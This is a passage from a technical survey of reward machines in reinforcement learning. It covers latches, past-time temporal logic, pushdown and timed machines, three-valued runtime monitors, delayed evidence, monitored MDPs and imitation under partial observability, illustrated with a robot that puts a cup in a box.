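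One repair is to count the latch as part of the environment state. The updates are then correct, but the agent can no longer use experience after a drop to learn about runs without one. The other repair is to recompute the latch for each imagined past. This requires giving the learner the latch's update rule, which effectively makes the latch a machine state.

Reuse requires one update per machine state at every step. That takes little computation for the cup machine but a lot for a machine that tracks ten objects.

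Replaying an experience in another machine state can also go wrong with momentary labels if the agent doesn't see the full state. In *Learning Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and colleagues warn that an experience may be possible in one machine state and impossible in another, so that replaying it introduces "unwanted bias". For example, the robot may have put the cup in either the box or a cupboard, both now shut, with the machine state recording which. In a run where the cup went into the box, the robot opens the box and sees it. Replaying this in the machine state for "cupboard" teaches the robot that it can find the cup in the box when the cup isn't there. The problem arises because a closed box looks the same with or without the cup inside, so the machine state carries information about what the robot will see next. If the robot saw the full state, the two cases would be different states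 with separate estimates, and this couldn't happen.

### The dropped key

A language model that writes reward machines has to make the same choice, and it can also omit the past event entirely. In the experiments of Creus Castanver and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote machines for small grid worlds in which an agent collects keys and opens doors. One copy of the model proposed a machine, and another criticised it after being told, among other things, to look for missing edge cases. For the UnlockPickup task, the first machine had no transition for dropping the key. A person pointed this out, the model added the transition, and the agent then solved the task.

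Without that transition, the machine's state still indicates that the agent has the key. The policy receives a description of the current subtask, so it would be told to open a door it can't open. Without human help, the model did include a transition for losing the key in the related DoorKey task.

The reward machine for UnlockToUnlock, where the agent needs a yellow key and then a red one, includes the event `lost_y_key`. The code returns true whenever the agent isn't carrying a yellow key, although the name suggests that the agent had the key and lost it. The event is therefore true at the start, before the agent has touched anything.

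This causes no trouble because of where the machine uses it. The relevant part is:

| Machine state | Proposition | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | `got_y_key` | $u_1$ | 0.1 |
| $u_1$ | `lost_y_key` | $u_0$ | −0.1 |
| $u_1$ | `door_y_opened` | $u_2$ | 0.2 |

The machine responds to `lost_y_key` only in $u_1$, not in $u_0$, and it can reach $u_1$ only after the agent has picked up the key. The machine state records that the agent had the key, and the detector checks that the agent doesn't have it now, so together they show that the key was lost. Losing the key also cancels the 0.1 reward from the pickup, so the agent can't build up reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping it. Since the detector depends only on the current state, replaying experiences in other machine states would be valid.

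The KeyCorridor machine from the same paper has no transition for losing the key. After `got_key` it stays in $u_2$ until the agent makes further progress, even if the key is lying on the floor. So $u_2$ means that the agent has picked up the key at some point, which is what a latch would record.

### A drop between two checks

"Not carrying the key now" can stand in for "dropped the key" only if something checks often enough. In these grid worlds it does. Picking up and dropping are separate actions, and the training loop evaluates the labels after each one. A physical robot might not be so lucky. Suppose its detector runs once a second:

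| Time | What happens | Detector's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The robot carries the key | carrying |
| 0.3 s | The key slips out | no check |
| 0.7 s | The robot has it again | no check |
| 1.0 s | The robot carries the key | carrying |

The machine stays in $u_1$ throughout. This is fine for UnlockToUnlock, where the agent only needs to have the key when it reaches the door, but it is wrong for "never dropped", and no later check will correct the error. If the fall happens at a random time relative to the checks, the checks miss a 0.4-second gap 60% of the time.

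A short-lived latch solves this. A fast loop checks the gripper, sets a bit if the object leaves it, reports the bit at the next machine step and then clears it. The machine receives an ordinary momentary event and records it by changing state. The label depends only on what happened between $s$ and $s'$, so reuse across machine states still works. For most tasks, it seems best to have the detector store events within a step and the machine store them across steps.

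### Rewards in past-time temporal logic

Researchers in planning faced the same choice two decades before reward machines. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, attached rewards to formulas of a temporal logic and gave an algorithm that turns such a problem into an ordinary MDP. The logic looks backwards from the present. An ordinary propositional formula picks out a set of states, while a past-time formula, as *Representing Rewards with PLTL* explains, picks out a set of finite sequences of states. It has four temporal operators:

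- *previously* $\varphi$: $\varphi$ was true one step ago.
- *once* $\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true now or was true at some earlier step.
- *always* $\varphi$: $\varphi$ has been true at every step so far.
- $\varphi$ *since* $\psi$: $\psi$ was true at some step, possibly this one, and $\varphi$ has been true at every step after it.

"Never dropped" is *always* (not *drop*), or equivalently not *once* *drop*. A reward for doing $G$ immediately after a command $C$ has the condition $G$ and *previously* $C$.

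To evaluate these formulas, a program doesn't need the whole history. Each can be computed from the present and its own value one step ago:

$$\begin{aligned} \textit{once } \varphi \;&\equiv\; \varphi \lor \textit{previously}\,(\textit{once } \varphi) \\ \varphi \textit{ since } \psi \;&\equiv\; \psi \lor \big(\varphi \land \textit{previously}\,(\varphi \textit{ since } \psi)\big) \end{aligned}$$

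The rule for *once* *drop* is the latch from the beginning of this section. The rule for *since* gives a bit that can turn off. For "the lid has stayed shut since the robot last saw the cup", the bit turns on when the robot sees the cup and turns off if the lid opens while the cup is out of view.

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, build a method on these bits. They add one true-or-false variable to the state for each temporal part of the formula, so there are at most as many new variables as temporal operators. The policy can use these variables because they are part of the state. The 1996 algorithm instead lists the new MDP's states explicitly and can produce the smallest MDP that makes the necessary distinctions.

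This is the same trade-off as between latches and machine states. Adding variables is quick and keeps the description short, but each variable still doubles the number of possible states, and some of the combinations may be useless. Bacchus and colleagues answer that a suitable planner can ignore a variable wherever it doesn't affect the best action. In their example, the reward is for delivering an item within five steps of an order, and the planner can ignore when the order came in if the weather is too bad to risk a delivery. They concede that some policies need all the memory. If the reward depends on whether $p$ was true exactly $n$ steps ago, the agent may have to remember its value at each of the last $n$ steps, which gives $2^n$ combinations.

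De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, compile each formula into an automaton that tracks whether the run so far satisfies it. They mostly use logics that look forward over a finite run, but they note that past-time formulas compile in a similar way. They then merge the automata, which older methods keep separate, into one transducer, an automaton that outputs a reward at each step, and minimise it. For "always not failure", the result has two states, one before the failure and one after.

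Merging the automata can greatly reduce the number of states. In their example, $n$ formulas each give a reward of 1 if one particular proposition, and no other, holds at one particular step. Keeping the automata separate multiplies the state space by at least about $n!$, while the merged machine needs only about $n$ states. The factorial somewhat overstates the older method's disadvantage, because it counts every tuple of automaton states, and most of those tuples never occur since all the automata count the same steps. The merged machine no longer records which formula a reward came from, so minimising the machine states loses some of the readability that is a reason to use them.

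The paper also gives an example that requires a very large reward machine. The agent performs sequences of $n$ actions, and after a command it must repeat a sequence it has already performed. A formula of length about $n^2$ can express this task, but a reward machine has to record which sequences the agent has performed. With two actions and $n = 3$, there are 8 possible sequences and $2^8 = 256$ sets of them. In general, the machine needs at least on the order of $2^{2^n}$ states. Eight latches, one for each sequence, would be enough for $n = 3$, although a policy that uses them must still handle all 256 cases.

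*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) compiles formulas in a logic with degrees of truth into monitors that give frequent partial rewards, rather than a reward only when a formula becomes true.

### Counting without a limit

Gretton proves that past-time logic can describe only regular patterns that involve no counting. Like ordinary linear temporal logic, it can't express whether a count is odd or even, though a reward machine with two states can. Neither a reward machine nor a fixed number of latches can keep a count that has no upper limit, which is needed to check whether two rooms have been visited equally often.

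*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack of symbols that can grow without limit. At each step the machine reads its state, the labels and the top symbol, then changes state and replaces the top symbol with a string of symbols, which may be empty. To compare the numbers of visits to the two rooms, say a kitchen and a hall, the machine responds to each kitchen visit by removing an H from the top of the stack if there is one and adding a K otherwise. For each hall visit, it removes a K if there is one on top and adds an H otherwise. The numbers of visits are equal exactly when the stack contains no K or H.

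The stack again raises the question of what the policy should see. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent finds a treasure in a maze and must return by the same path, so the stack stores its moves. With four directions and paths of up to ten moves, there are 1,398,101 possible stacks, and a policy that sees the whole stack has to treat each as a separate case. But the top symbol alone determines the next move back, and it has only five possible values, counting an empty stack.

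In the experiments, the agent that saw only the top symbol learned the task in mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells, while the agent that saw the whole stack learned it only in the smallest. The paper also tested counting reward automata, an earlier design that stores numbers instead of a stack. An agent using one learned the task in the smallest maze with ordinary Q-learning. When it replayed experiences for every possible counter value, it never learned the task, probably because the number of possible values grows exponentially with the length of the path. This replay helped a lot in a simpler counting task, where there are few values to replay.

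So hiding memory from the policy can be an advantage, and Varricchione and colleagues give a test for when it is safe. The test is to solve the task with the whole stack visible, then compare situations that differ only below the top $k$ symbols. If such situations always have the same value and the same best actions, a policy that sees only the top $k$ symbols can do as well as one that sees the whole stack. This is impossible to check directly for an unlimited stack, so they suggest capping the stack's size, for example at the length of a run.

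The same test works for a latch. It is stricter than necessary, because with discounted rewards the situations only need to share a best action. In the inspection-tray task, a fallen cup goes on the tray and any other cup goes in the box, so the best actions differ and the policy needs the bit as input. If a drop rules out any further reward, every action is equally good afterwards, including the one that would have been best without the drop, so the policy doesn't need the bit.

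A policy could also learn to remember the past by itself, using a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. Varricchione and colleagues compared a recurrent agent with one that used a pushdown machine's stack. In their game, the agent touches eight numbered balls and must then touch other balls in an order that depends on whether the earlier numbers were odd or even. On the smaller of two maps, the recurrent agent improved but didn't match the agent with the pushdown machine. On the larger map, only the agent with the machine learned the task.

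## Conditions whose truth is settled only later

A latch or a machine state can store an event only after a detector has caught it. Sometimes there is nothing to catch yet, for one of three reasons:

- The evidence is late. A driver runs a red light, and the fine comes in the post a week later. Nothing the driver does during that week changes whether the light was red.
- The proposition is about the future. Whether "the seed will sprout" is true still depends on the weather and on whether the agent waters the seed. "The lid stays closed until delivery" is another example.
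- The episode ends first. A training run stops after 500 steps, and the seed is still under the soil.

### Three verdicts

Engineers who write monitors, programs that check a system while it runs, have the same difficulty with temporal logic. A formula describes a run that may go on for ever, but the monitor has only the part up to now, the prefix. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts. For a prefix $u$ and a formula $\varphi$,

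$$[u \models \varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if every infinite continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ \text{false} & \text{if no infinite continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ ? & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The question mark means "not yet known". The other two verdicts are final, since no continuation can overturn them.

Suppose the cup robot has shut the lid and must now carry the box to a customer without the lid coming open. The formula is *lid-closed* until *delivered*, and monitoring begins when the lid shuts. The monitor has one state per verdict. It stays at "?" while the lid is closed and the box is on its way. A delivery takes it to true, and an open lid before delivery takes it to false. Here it is on two runs:

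| Step | Run A | Verdict | Run B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot shuts the lid | ? | The robot shuts the lid | ? |
| 1 | It carries the box | ? | It carries the box | ? |
| 2 | It carries the box | ? | The lid pops open | false |
| 3 | It delivers the box | true | It shuts the lid again | false |
| 4 | The customer opens the lid | true | It delivers the box | false |

A reward machine can use the monitor's states as its own and give a reward of 1 when it enters the true state. It stays in the "?" state, without giving a reward, until there is a verdict.

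Bauer and colleagues build a monitor for any formula by combining two automata. One tracks whether the run can still satisfy the formula, and the other tracks whether it can still violate it. Once only one of these is possible, the verdict is final, so the monitor gives it as early as possible. The number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case, but in their tests on formulas from real specifications, the number of states was in the same range as the length.

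### What a finite run can confirm or refute

| Condition | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually *delivered* | yes, by a delivery | no |
| Always not *drop* | no | yes, by a drop |
| *lid-closed* until *delivered* | yes, by a delivery | yes, if the lid opens first |
| *in-box* at the next step | yes | yes |
| The robot returns to its charger again and again, for ever | no | no |

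A single delivery confirms "eventually delivered", but a robot that hasn't delivered the box after a million steps may still do so. One drop refutes an "always" condition such as "never dropped", but a million steps without a drop don't confirm it, because the robot may drop the box on the next step.

A robot that drives around forever with the lid shut violates the "until" condition, which requires a delivery, but the verdict stays at "?". Even so, *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) uses "until" to make the point that one more step can always confirm the formula or refute it.

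Returning to the charger again and again is a worse case, because any finite run can continue in a way that satisfies the condition or in a way that violates it. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix ugly if no finite continuation leads to a final verdict, and here every prefix is ugly. "Whenever the lid opens, it eventually closes again" has the same problem, although it looks like a sensible requirement. Such conditions are common. In a collection of software specifications, 43 of 97 usable formulas produced a monitor with a single state that always outputs "?". *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) cites the same finding as 44%. A reward machine that gives reward only on final verdicts would never give any for these conditions.

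Bauer and colleagues call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefix, and they credit the idea to Pnueli and Zaks. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) notes two readings of Pnueli and Zaks. The usual one requires that a verdict is still possible after every prefix, but the original intent seems closer to requiring this after at least one prefix. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) gives an example where the two readings differ, in which $p$ must be true now and also true infinitely often. If $p$ means that the robot is at its charger, the first observation refutes the condition when the robot starts elsewhere, but no verdict will ever come when it starts at the charger. The stricter reading is safer for rewards, since this condition can produce failures but never a success.

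Even the stricter reading doesn't guarantee a verdict on every run. Applied to the box, a formula from Bauer and colleagues requires the lid to be shut or ajar until delivery, or else shut for ever. This formula has no ugly prefix. But if the box never arrives, a lid that stays shut satisfies the formula and one that stays ajar violates it, yet the monitor outputs "?" for ever in both cases.

### When the episode ends

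The end of a training episode can settle whether a condition held. If the robot hasn't dropped the cup by the last step, it has satisfied "never dropped" for the whole episode. Monitors for finite runs can therefore give more detailed verdicts before the run ends. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) calls a prefix necessarily good if every way of completing the run satisfies the formula, and possibly good if at least one does. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, turn a monitor into a reward machine with four verdicts: true, currently true, currently false and false. For example, "never dropped" is currently true until a drop or the end of the episode, and "eventually delivered" is currently false until a delivery.

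However, ending the run can change what a condition means. If the run ends today, a seed that would have sprouted tomorrow counts as one that didn't sprout. A requirement to visit a place "again and again" becomes a requirement to be there at the last step, because no later visit is possible. A robot required to keep returning to its charger could therefore ignore the charger all day and still meet the requirement by arriving just before the run ends.

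Provisional verdicts also need care when they trigger rewards. In the machines of Donnelly and colleagues, both "true" and "currently true" lead to a terminal success state. This works for their tasks, in which an agent visits letters on a grid in a given order. It would not work for a condition like "never dropped", which is "currently true" from the start, because the run would end in success before the robot had done anything.

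Adalat and Belardinelli instead compute their partial rewards from labels between 0 and 1. For "eventually", the monitor stores the highest value so far, and for "always", the lowest. Once the agent violates a safety condition (one that forbids something), the reward stays at a fixed value of zero or less for the rest of the run. In their experiments, these monitors did at least as well as ones that give reward only when the formula is satisfied, and better in some environments. But if the formula is just a safety condition like "never dropped", a robot gets full reward from the first step and keeps getting it even if it never touches the cup.

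### Late evidence and missing evidence

Suppose a video classifier reports each drop five steps after it happens. The cup slips at step 1, the robot recovers it, and the lid closes at step 4. The report arrives at step 6, after the original cup machine has given its reward and ended the run.

The machine can handle this by waiting in pending states for five steps after the lid closes, then giving the reward if no report has come in and going to $u_R$ otherwise. Five steps are enough because no drop can happen after the lid closes. If the reporting delay has no upper limit, no fixed wait is certain to be long enough. Waiting also doesn't help if nobody filmed the drop.

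A monitor that outputs only "?" doesn't distinguish these situations. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) splits the open verdict into several. One means that the monitor can't reach a conclusion yet. Another means that no continuation will let it determine whether the formula is true or false, so waiting won't help. Two more, "unknown, but never violated" and "unknown, but never satisfied", mean that the monitor will never be able to establish a violation or satisfaction, respectively. If something blocks the camera for one step, the condition "never dropped" gets the verdict "unknown, but never satisfied", because a later visible drop can still refute it, but later careful handling can't make up for the missing frame.

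A reward can also be delayed when the label is immediate. In the traffic-light task of Li and colleagues, the true labels change the machine's state as soon as the car runs the red light, and that state records the violation until the car returns home and the penalty is applied. The designer chose this delay, which works only if the agent can't postpone the penalty. If the penalty were larger than the reward for coming home, an agent that knew it had run the light would do better to stay away.

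### Repairs and their prices

**Waiting in a pending state** keeps the original condition, but it makes learning harder. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that comes 100 steps late is worth only 0.37. The agent also needs to see the pending state, like any other memory that affects the best action. Donnelly and colleagues tested this on their letter grid, where the agent failed if it visited a letter too early. Agents that saw the monitor's state learned the task within 1,000 episodes, even when rewarded only for verdicts. Agents trained with an earlier system that hides the monitor's state didn't learn it reliably.

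**Adding a deadline** makes an "eventually" condition refutable. "The lid closes again within ten steps of opening" fails once ten steps pass with the lid still open. But the deadline changes the task. Suppose a healthy seed that hasn't sprouted yet has a 20% chance of sprouting each day. A ten-day deadline wrongly fails 11% of healthy seeds. A twenty-day deadline wrongly fails only about 1%, but it doubles the time needed to reject a dead seed.

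The task also requires counting the days, for which an ordinary reward machine needs a chain of states. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks instead. A transition in its timed reward machine can reset clocks and can require, for example, that the taxi picks up its passenger while a clock reads at most 14. The machine can also subtract reward for time spent in a state. The agent chooses how long to wait before each action.

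The policy needs the clock values as input, which multiplies the number of states. The simulated taxi has 500 environment states and one of the machines has 6 states. With whole-number clocks, the combination has 51,000 states, or 17 clock settings for each pair. With real-valued time, handled by grouping clock values that satisfy the same constraints, it has about 1.4 million. The learner visited only 1,050 states with whole-number clocks and 3,148 with real-valued time, because most combinations can't occur. Real-valued time can also leave the agent without a best policy. If the agent must wait for more than zero seconds and waiting reduces its reward, it can always do better by halving the wait.

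Roy and colleagues also extend the reuse of experience to clocks, so one step updates the estimates for nearby clock values and other waiting times. This raised rewards considerably and shortened episodes.

Another experiment compared a reward given only at the end of the task with rewards for meeting each time limit. The taxi had to pick up a passenger after at least 12 time units, reach a green zone within the next 15 and drop the passenger off within 15 more. The agent failed to learn this reliably with only the final reward, but succeeded with rewards for each time limit. Donnelly and colleagues found no need for intermediate rewards, probably because their agent only had to find a short sequence of letters and never had to time its moves. Intermediate rewards do not change what counts as completing the task, but they can change which policy earns the most reward.

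**Rewarding an early sign** avoids the wait. The machine could give the reward when a green tip breaks the soil, or when the robot sets off with the lid shut. The sign can be wrong, and an agent may learn to produce the sign without the outcome. The machine could take the reward back later, but discounting shrinks later penalties, so cancelling a reward of 1 given 100 steps earlier takes a penalty of about 2.7 at the same discount of 0.99. If the episode ends before the penalty, the agent keeps the reward.

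**Extending the episode** leaves time for late evidence, but the learner gets fewer episodes from the same number of steps. If the task takes 50 steps and the verdict takes another 200, it gets a fifth as many. When a time limit ends a run before the verdict, the learner can use its estimate of the pending state's value instead of zero, but it can learn that estimate only from runs that lasted until a verdict. Another option is to start the next episode at once and fill in the missing reward when the verdict comes. This works when the delay comes from a slow video classifier, but not when the evidence is a crack that takes an hour to show and the robot needs the same cup for its next attempt.

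## Propositions hidden from the agent and propositions hidden from the reward

Late evidence helps only if it reaches whatever computes the reward, which may be separate from the robot. In a simulator, a program can compute the reward from the full state while the policy receives only camera images. A physical robot usually has no such program, so its reward must also be computed from sensor readings. A proposition can therefore be hidden from the policy, from the reward, from both or from neither.

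### Four combinations

Suppose the robot has put the cup in the box, left the room and come back to find the lid closed. A visitor may have taken the cup. The robot should earn 1 for handing over the box if the cup is inside and 0 if the box is empty. The reward source is the program, person or sensor that determines which reward the robot gets.

| | The reward source can tell whether the cup is there | The reward source can't tell |
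|---|---|---|
| The policy can tell | The box is glass, and both the robot and a supervisor can see into it | The robot feels the weight of the box in its wrist, but the supervisor sees only a closed lid on video |
| The policy can't tell | A simulator reads the cup's position, but the policy receives images of a closed lid | The robot's camera is the only source of information, and it shows a closed lid |

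The earlier test with pairs of runs applies to the reward source and the policy separately. Two runs receive the same reward if they give the reward source the same data, and the policy chooses its next action with the same probabilities in both runs if they give it the same history.

With a glass box, neither limit matters. In the simulator, the reward is correct, so training pushes the policy towards the task the designer meant, but the policy has to act without information about the cup's location. The robot with the wrist sensor could do the task perfectly, but it gets no extra reward for replacing a missing cup, because full and empty boxes look the same to the supervisor. If the camera is the only source of information, the designer can reward only a guess or a proxy, and can't measure how often the robot succeeds.

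### What true labels tell the agent

Li and colleagues prove that showing the agent the true labels can change optimal behaviour only if the environment is partially observable. Their Theorem 4.3 shows that, in a fully observable environment, every policy for the task with labels has a counterpart for the task without them, and vice versa, that behaves identically and has the same expected return. A policy may have no such counterpart if the environment is partially observable.

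In the fully observable case, the agent doesn't need to receive the labels because it can work them out from its history. The theorem concerns only the best possible behaviour, and an agent without labels may take much longer to learn it.

For the partially observable case, the proof gives a counterexample with two states that look the same. The state never changes, and it determines which action is rewarded. An agent with labels knows the state after one step, while an agent without them can only guess. The example needs a small repair because its only proposition doesn't include the action, which a simple reward machine would need to compute the reward.

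A version with two boxes avoids this. The cup is in the left or the right box with equal probability, and both are closed. The robot has one chance to point to the box with the cup, for a reward of 1. Before that it can wait for free, or lift a lid at a cost of 0.1 to find out where the cup is. The propositions are *cup-left*, *points-left*, *points-right* and *lifts-lid*. If the robot waits, its camera image doesn't change, but the true label is {*cup-left*} in half of the runs and empty in the others. Ignoring discounting, the average rewards are:

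| What the policy receives | What it learns to do | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | Lift a lid, then point | 0.9 |
| Images and true labels | Wait one step, then point where the label indicates | 1 |
| Images and true labels in training, but only images afterwards | Wait one step, then always point right, because the label is always empty | 0.5 |

With the labels present, lifting the lid loses 0.1 reward for no benefit, so a policy trained with them never learns to lift it. That policy does worse once the labels are removed than a policy trained without them.

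Removing the labels from the policy's inputs may not stop the leak, because the machine state and the reward can carry the same information. If the robot can try again after a mistake and the policy receives its last reward as an input, one failure reveals that the cup is in the other box.

### Restraining bolts

In Star Wars, a restraining bolt limits what a droid can do. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) uses the name for a task specification that has its own sensors. The agent and the bolt observe non-overlapping sets of features of the world. The bolt evaluates temporal formulas over its own features. It sends the agent the rewards for satisfying the formulas and the current state of the automaton that tracks each formula, but not the features themselves.

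One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot can sense its own position and the locations of the people and items, but it can't identify anyone or remember who has received what. The bolt has access to each person's identity, age and items received, and it requires the robot to give everyone exactly one drink and one snack and serve no alcohol to minors. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to do this after about a minute.

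According to the paper's main theorem, the agent can learn an optimal policy by treating the pair of automaton state $q$ and agent features $s$ as an ordinary MDP state. The proof drops the bolt's current features because the next automaton state depends only on $q$ and the bolt's *next* features, but those next features can depend on the current ones.

The problem appears in the two-box example if the bolt has access to the cup's location and the robot can keep pointing until it is correct. The automaton stays in one state until then, and the robot's camera always shows two closed boxes, so a policy that receives only $q$ and $s$ can't distinguish its second try from its first. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best such policy points at random each time and has a value of about 0.91. A robot that remembers its first try can point left and then right, for a value of 0.95. The theorem therefore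 also needs the assumption that the bolt's hidden features affect what happens next only through $q$ and $s$.

The party may satisfy this assumption because the guests sit in fixed places, so a guest's location can indicate their age. If guests changed seats between runs, the robot might not find out that someone was a minor until it had served them alcohol. Another of the paper's examples, the video game Breakout, doesn't satisfy the assumption because the agent sees the paddle and the ball but not the bricks, which affect where the ball goes next. The agent still learned to clear the columns from left to right, as the bolt required. Training took an hour when the agent could only move the paddle, and five minutes on a slightly larger wall when it could also shoot. Violating the assumption is therefore not always a practical problem, although De Giacomo and colleagues chose the time limits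 so that training would find a policy that met the specification.

The bolt's output is an extra sensor for the agent, like the label in the two-box task, but the bolt is meant to stay attached. It uses simulated sensors in training and real ones afterwards, and the paper suggests a commercial face-recognition service for the party. This works only if the real sensors can determine the same propositions. The paper doesn't guarantee that a trained agent will satisfy the specification, because a designer can ask for something impossible.

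### Monitored Markov decision processes

A restraining bolt always delivers its rewards, whereas *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that sometimes don't see their rewards. Its example is a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors in the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, even though the spill is just as bad.

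In their model, the environment produces a reward $r^{\text{e}}_t$ at every step. A separate process, the monitor, determines what the agent sees, which is either a number $\hat r^{\text{e}}_t$ or the symbol $\bot$, meaning "no reward observed". The monitor has its own states, such as whether the owner is home, and its own actions, such as asking for feedback. It also has its own reward $r^{\text{m}}_t$, which can represent the cost of asking. The agent should maximise

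$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\left(r^{\text{e}}_t + r^{\text{m}}_t\right)\right]$$

although it sees $\hat r^{\text{e}}_t$ in place of $r^{\text{e}}_t$. It does see the full state of the environment, so this is the case of the robot with the wrist sensor.

The symbol $\bot$ means that the agent did not see the reward, which is different from seeing a reward of zero. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) points out that an agent with sparse rewards sees all of them, and most are zero. In experiments on a 3-by-3 grid, the goal gave a reward of 1, some cells gave a penalty of 10, and seeing the reward carried a penalty of 0.2 per step. An agent that counted missing rewards as 0 walked across the penalty cells without asking for feedback. An agent that skipped its update whenever the reward was missing learned to ask for feedback at every step. A third approach worked, which was to store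 the average observed reward for each cell and action and use it whenever the reward was missing. This method provably converges to an optimal policy if the agent can eventually observe every reward and the monitor never reports a false one.

If some rewards can never be observed, exploration can't reveal the best policy. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi et al., 2025) instead looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across all the tasks that the agent can't tell apart from its own. In effect, the agent assumes the lowest possible value for every reward it can never see. In the paper's example, going up leads to gold, going right to a snake, and going left to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the agent never sees which. It learns to go up, even if the treasure is on the left. The paper proves a bound on the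 number of samples its algorithm needs, the first for this setting, and the algorithm learned faster than an earlier method in more than four dozen benchmarks.

This caution has a drawback for the cup robot. If the supervisor never opens the box, the robot assumes that handing it over earns 0, whether or not it has checked for the cup. It will then prefer any small reward it can see.

In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) replace the table of average rewards with a neural network that can predict rewards for situations where the agent has never observed one. They tested it on a simulated robot that tends eight plants, earning 1 for watering a dry plant and losing 1 for watering a wet one. The robot behaved almost optimally in some tasks that cannot be solved with a table. But the network can extrapolate wrongly, for example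 by predicting the same reward for watering a cactus after seeing rewards only for ferns. To address this, they sample several reward models and optimise the average result under the worst few.

A reward model can replace an absent supervisor only if the reward can be inferred from the model's inputs. Suppose the supervisor opens the lid in some training runs. The robot with the wrist sensor can learn from those runs that light boxes earn 0, and apply this when nobody checks. The robot with only a camera sees the same closed lid every time, so its model can learn only the average reward.

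### Are simulator labels in training enough?

A natural response is to train in a simulator, where the true labels are available, and then install the finished policy on the robot. A fixed policy doesn't need a reward, so the robot doesn't have to compute one. Li and colleagues, who use the true reward only in training, prove that the task is then an ordinary POMDP in which the hidden state is the pair $\langle s,u \rangle$. Using a simulator solves the reward problem during training, as long as the policy doesn't receive the labels as inputs.

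The policy still has to remember what it saw or go and look. A correct reward makes this worth learning but doesn't make it easy to learn. In three of the four environments Li and colleagues tested, a recurrent network trained on the true reward alone made little progress. Agents did better with a separate model that estimated the machine state or the labels from the history. In those three environments, the researchers trained this model on 2,000 simulated episodes with true labels, so the simulator had to provide labels as well as the reward.

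Another way to use the simulator is to train a teacher policy that sees the full state and have a student policy copy it from images. Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, show how this can fail, using an example with the same rewards as the two boxes. There are two doors, one of them correct. Listening reveals which one but reduces the reward by 0.1. The teacher sees the correct door in the state, so it never listens. The student copies the teacher, so it never learns to listen either. It picks a door at random and earns 0.5 on average, instead of the 0.9 it would get by listening first.

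Copying can reduce the student's reward even when the student cannot gather information. In a second version without listening, the left door gives a reward of 2 when it is correct, and the right door gives 1 when it is correct. The student again copies the teacher's average behaviour and gets an average reward of 0.75, but always choosing the left door would give an average of 1. The teacher's actions show which door is correct but not how large its reward is.

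In an example from *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), the goal is at one end of a corridor, and the student starts in the middle and can see only nearby cells. The teacher walks straight to the goal, but a student without memory learns to step left or right at random until an end comes into view. If the ends are ten cells away and the student sees one cell ahead, it takes 81 steps on average to see an end this way, compared with 9 if it keeps walking in one direction.

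*RAIL* (2026) shows that copying the teacher loses nothing if, given the student's observation, the teacher's extra information makes no difference to the teacher's action. Li, Xie and Lu instead train the teacher and student together, repeatedly adjusting the teacher towards behaviour the student can imitate. They prove that, in an idealised version of this method, the student's updates match those of direct reinforcement learning, so the student can learn to listen.

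Simulator labels also describe only the simulated world. Suppose that a successful delivery gives a reward of 1, that opening the lid to check subtracts 0.2, and that a robot that finds the box empty can fetch another cup. Checking then always yields 0.8. If simulated visitors take the cup 10% of the time, handing over the box unchecked yields 0.9 on average, so the policy learns not to check. If real visitors take it 40% of the time, the same policy averages only 0.6, even though every label was correct in simulation.

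Correcting this means training on the real robot, where the labels aren't available. Research on noisy labels often assumes that the agent still receives some correct information. In Parac and colleagues' work, the agent's labels are unreliable, but it receives correct signals at every step for whether the run has ended and whether it has reached the goal. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022), the agent likewise receives the true reward, while its labels come from imperfect sensors.

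Verginis and colleagues give an example in which labels and rewards can conflict. The sensors report an office in two neighbouring cells, but only one is real, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee there. Suppose the agent can stay where it is for a step. Staying in the false office and moving from there to the real one both produce the labels "office, office", but only the move earns the reward, so no reward machine over these labels can produce both outcomes. The agent can still detect the conflict because it receives the true reward. A robot whose reward also came from these sensors would have no sign that anything was wrong. Li and colleagues leave training without true rewards to future work.

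In practice, a person can open the box after some runs. If the person checks a random tenth of them, the robot can learn from those runs alone without bias, though it needs about ten times as many runs. If the person comes only when the robot calls, the checked runs are not a fair sample, since a robot that calls only when the box feels heavy will have a perfect record on the checked runs.

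## Reward machines as memory in partly observable environments

A robot that gets no labels from a simulator may still find everything it needs in its own history, provided it remembers the right parts. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues proposed using the states of a reward machine as this memory in 2019 (*Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*) and extended the work in 2021. Their labels depend only on observations and actions, so the agent can compute them itself.

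### The cookie domain

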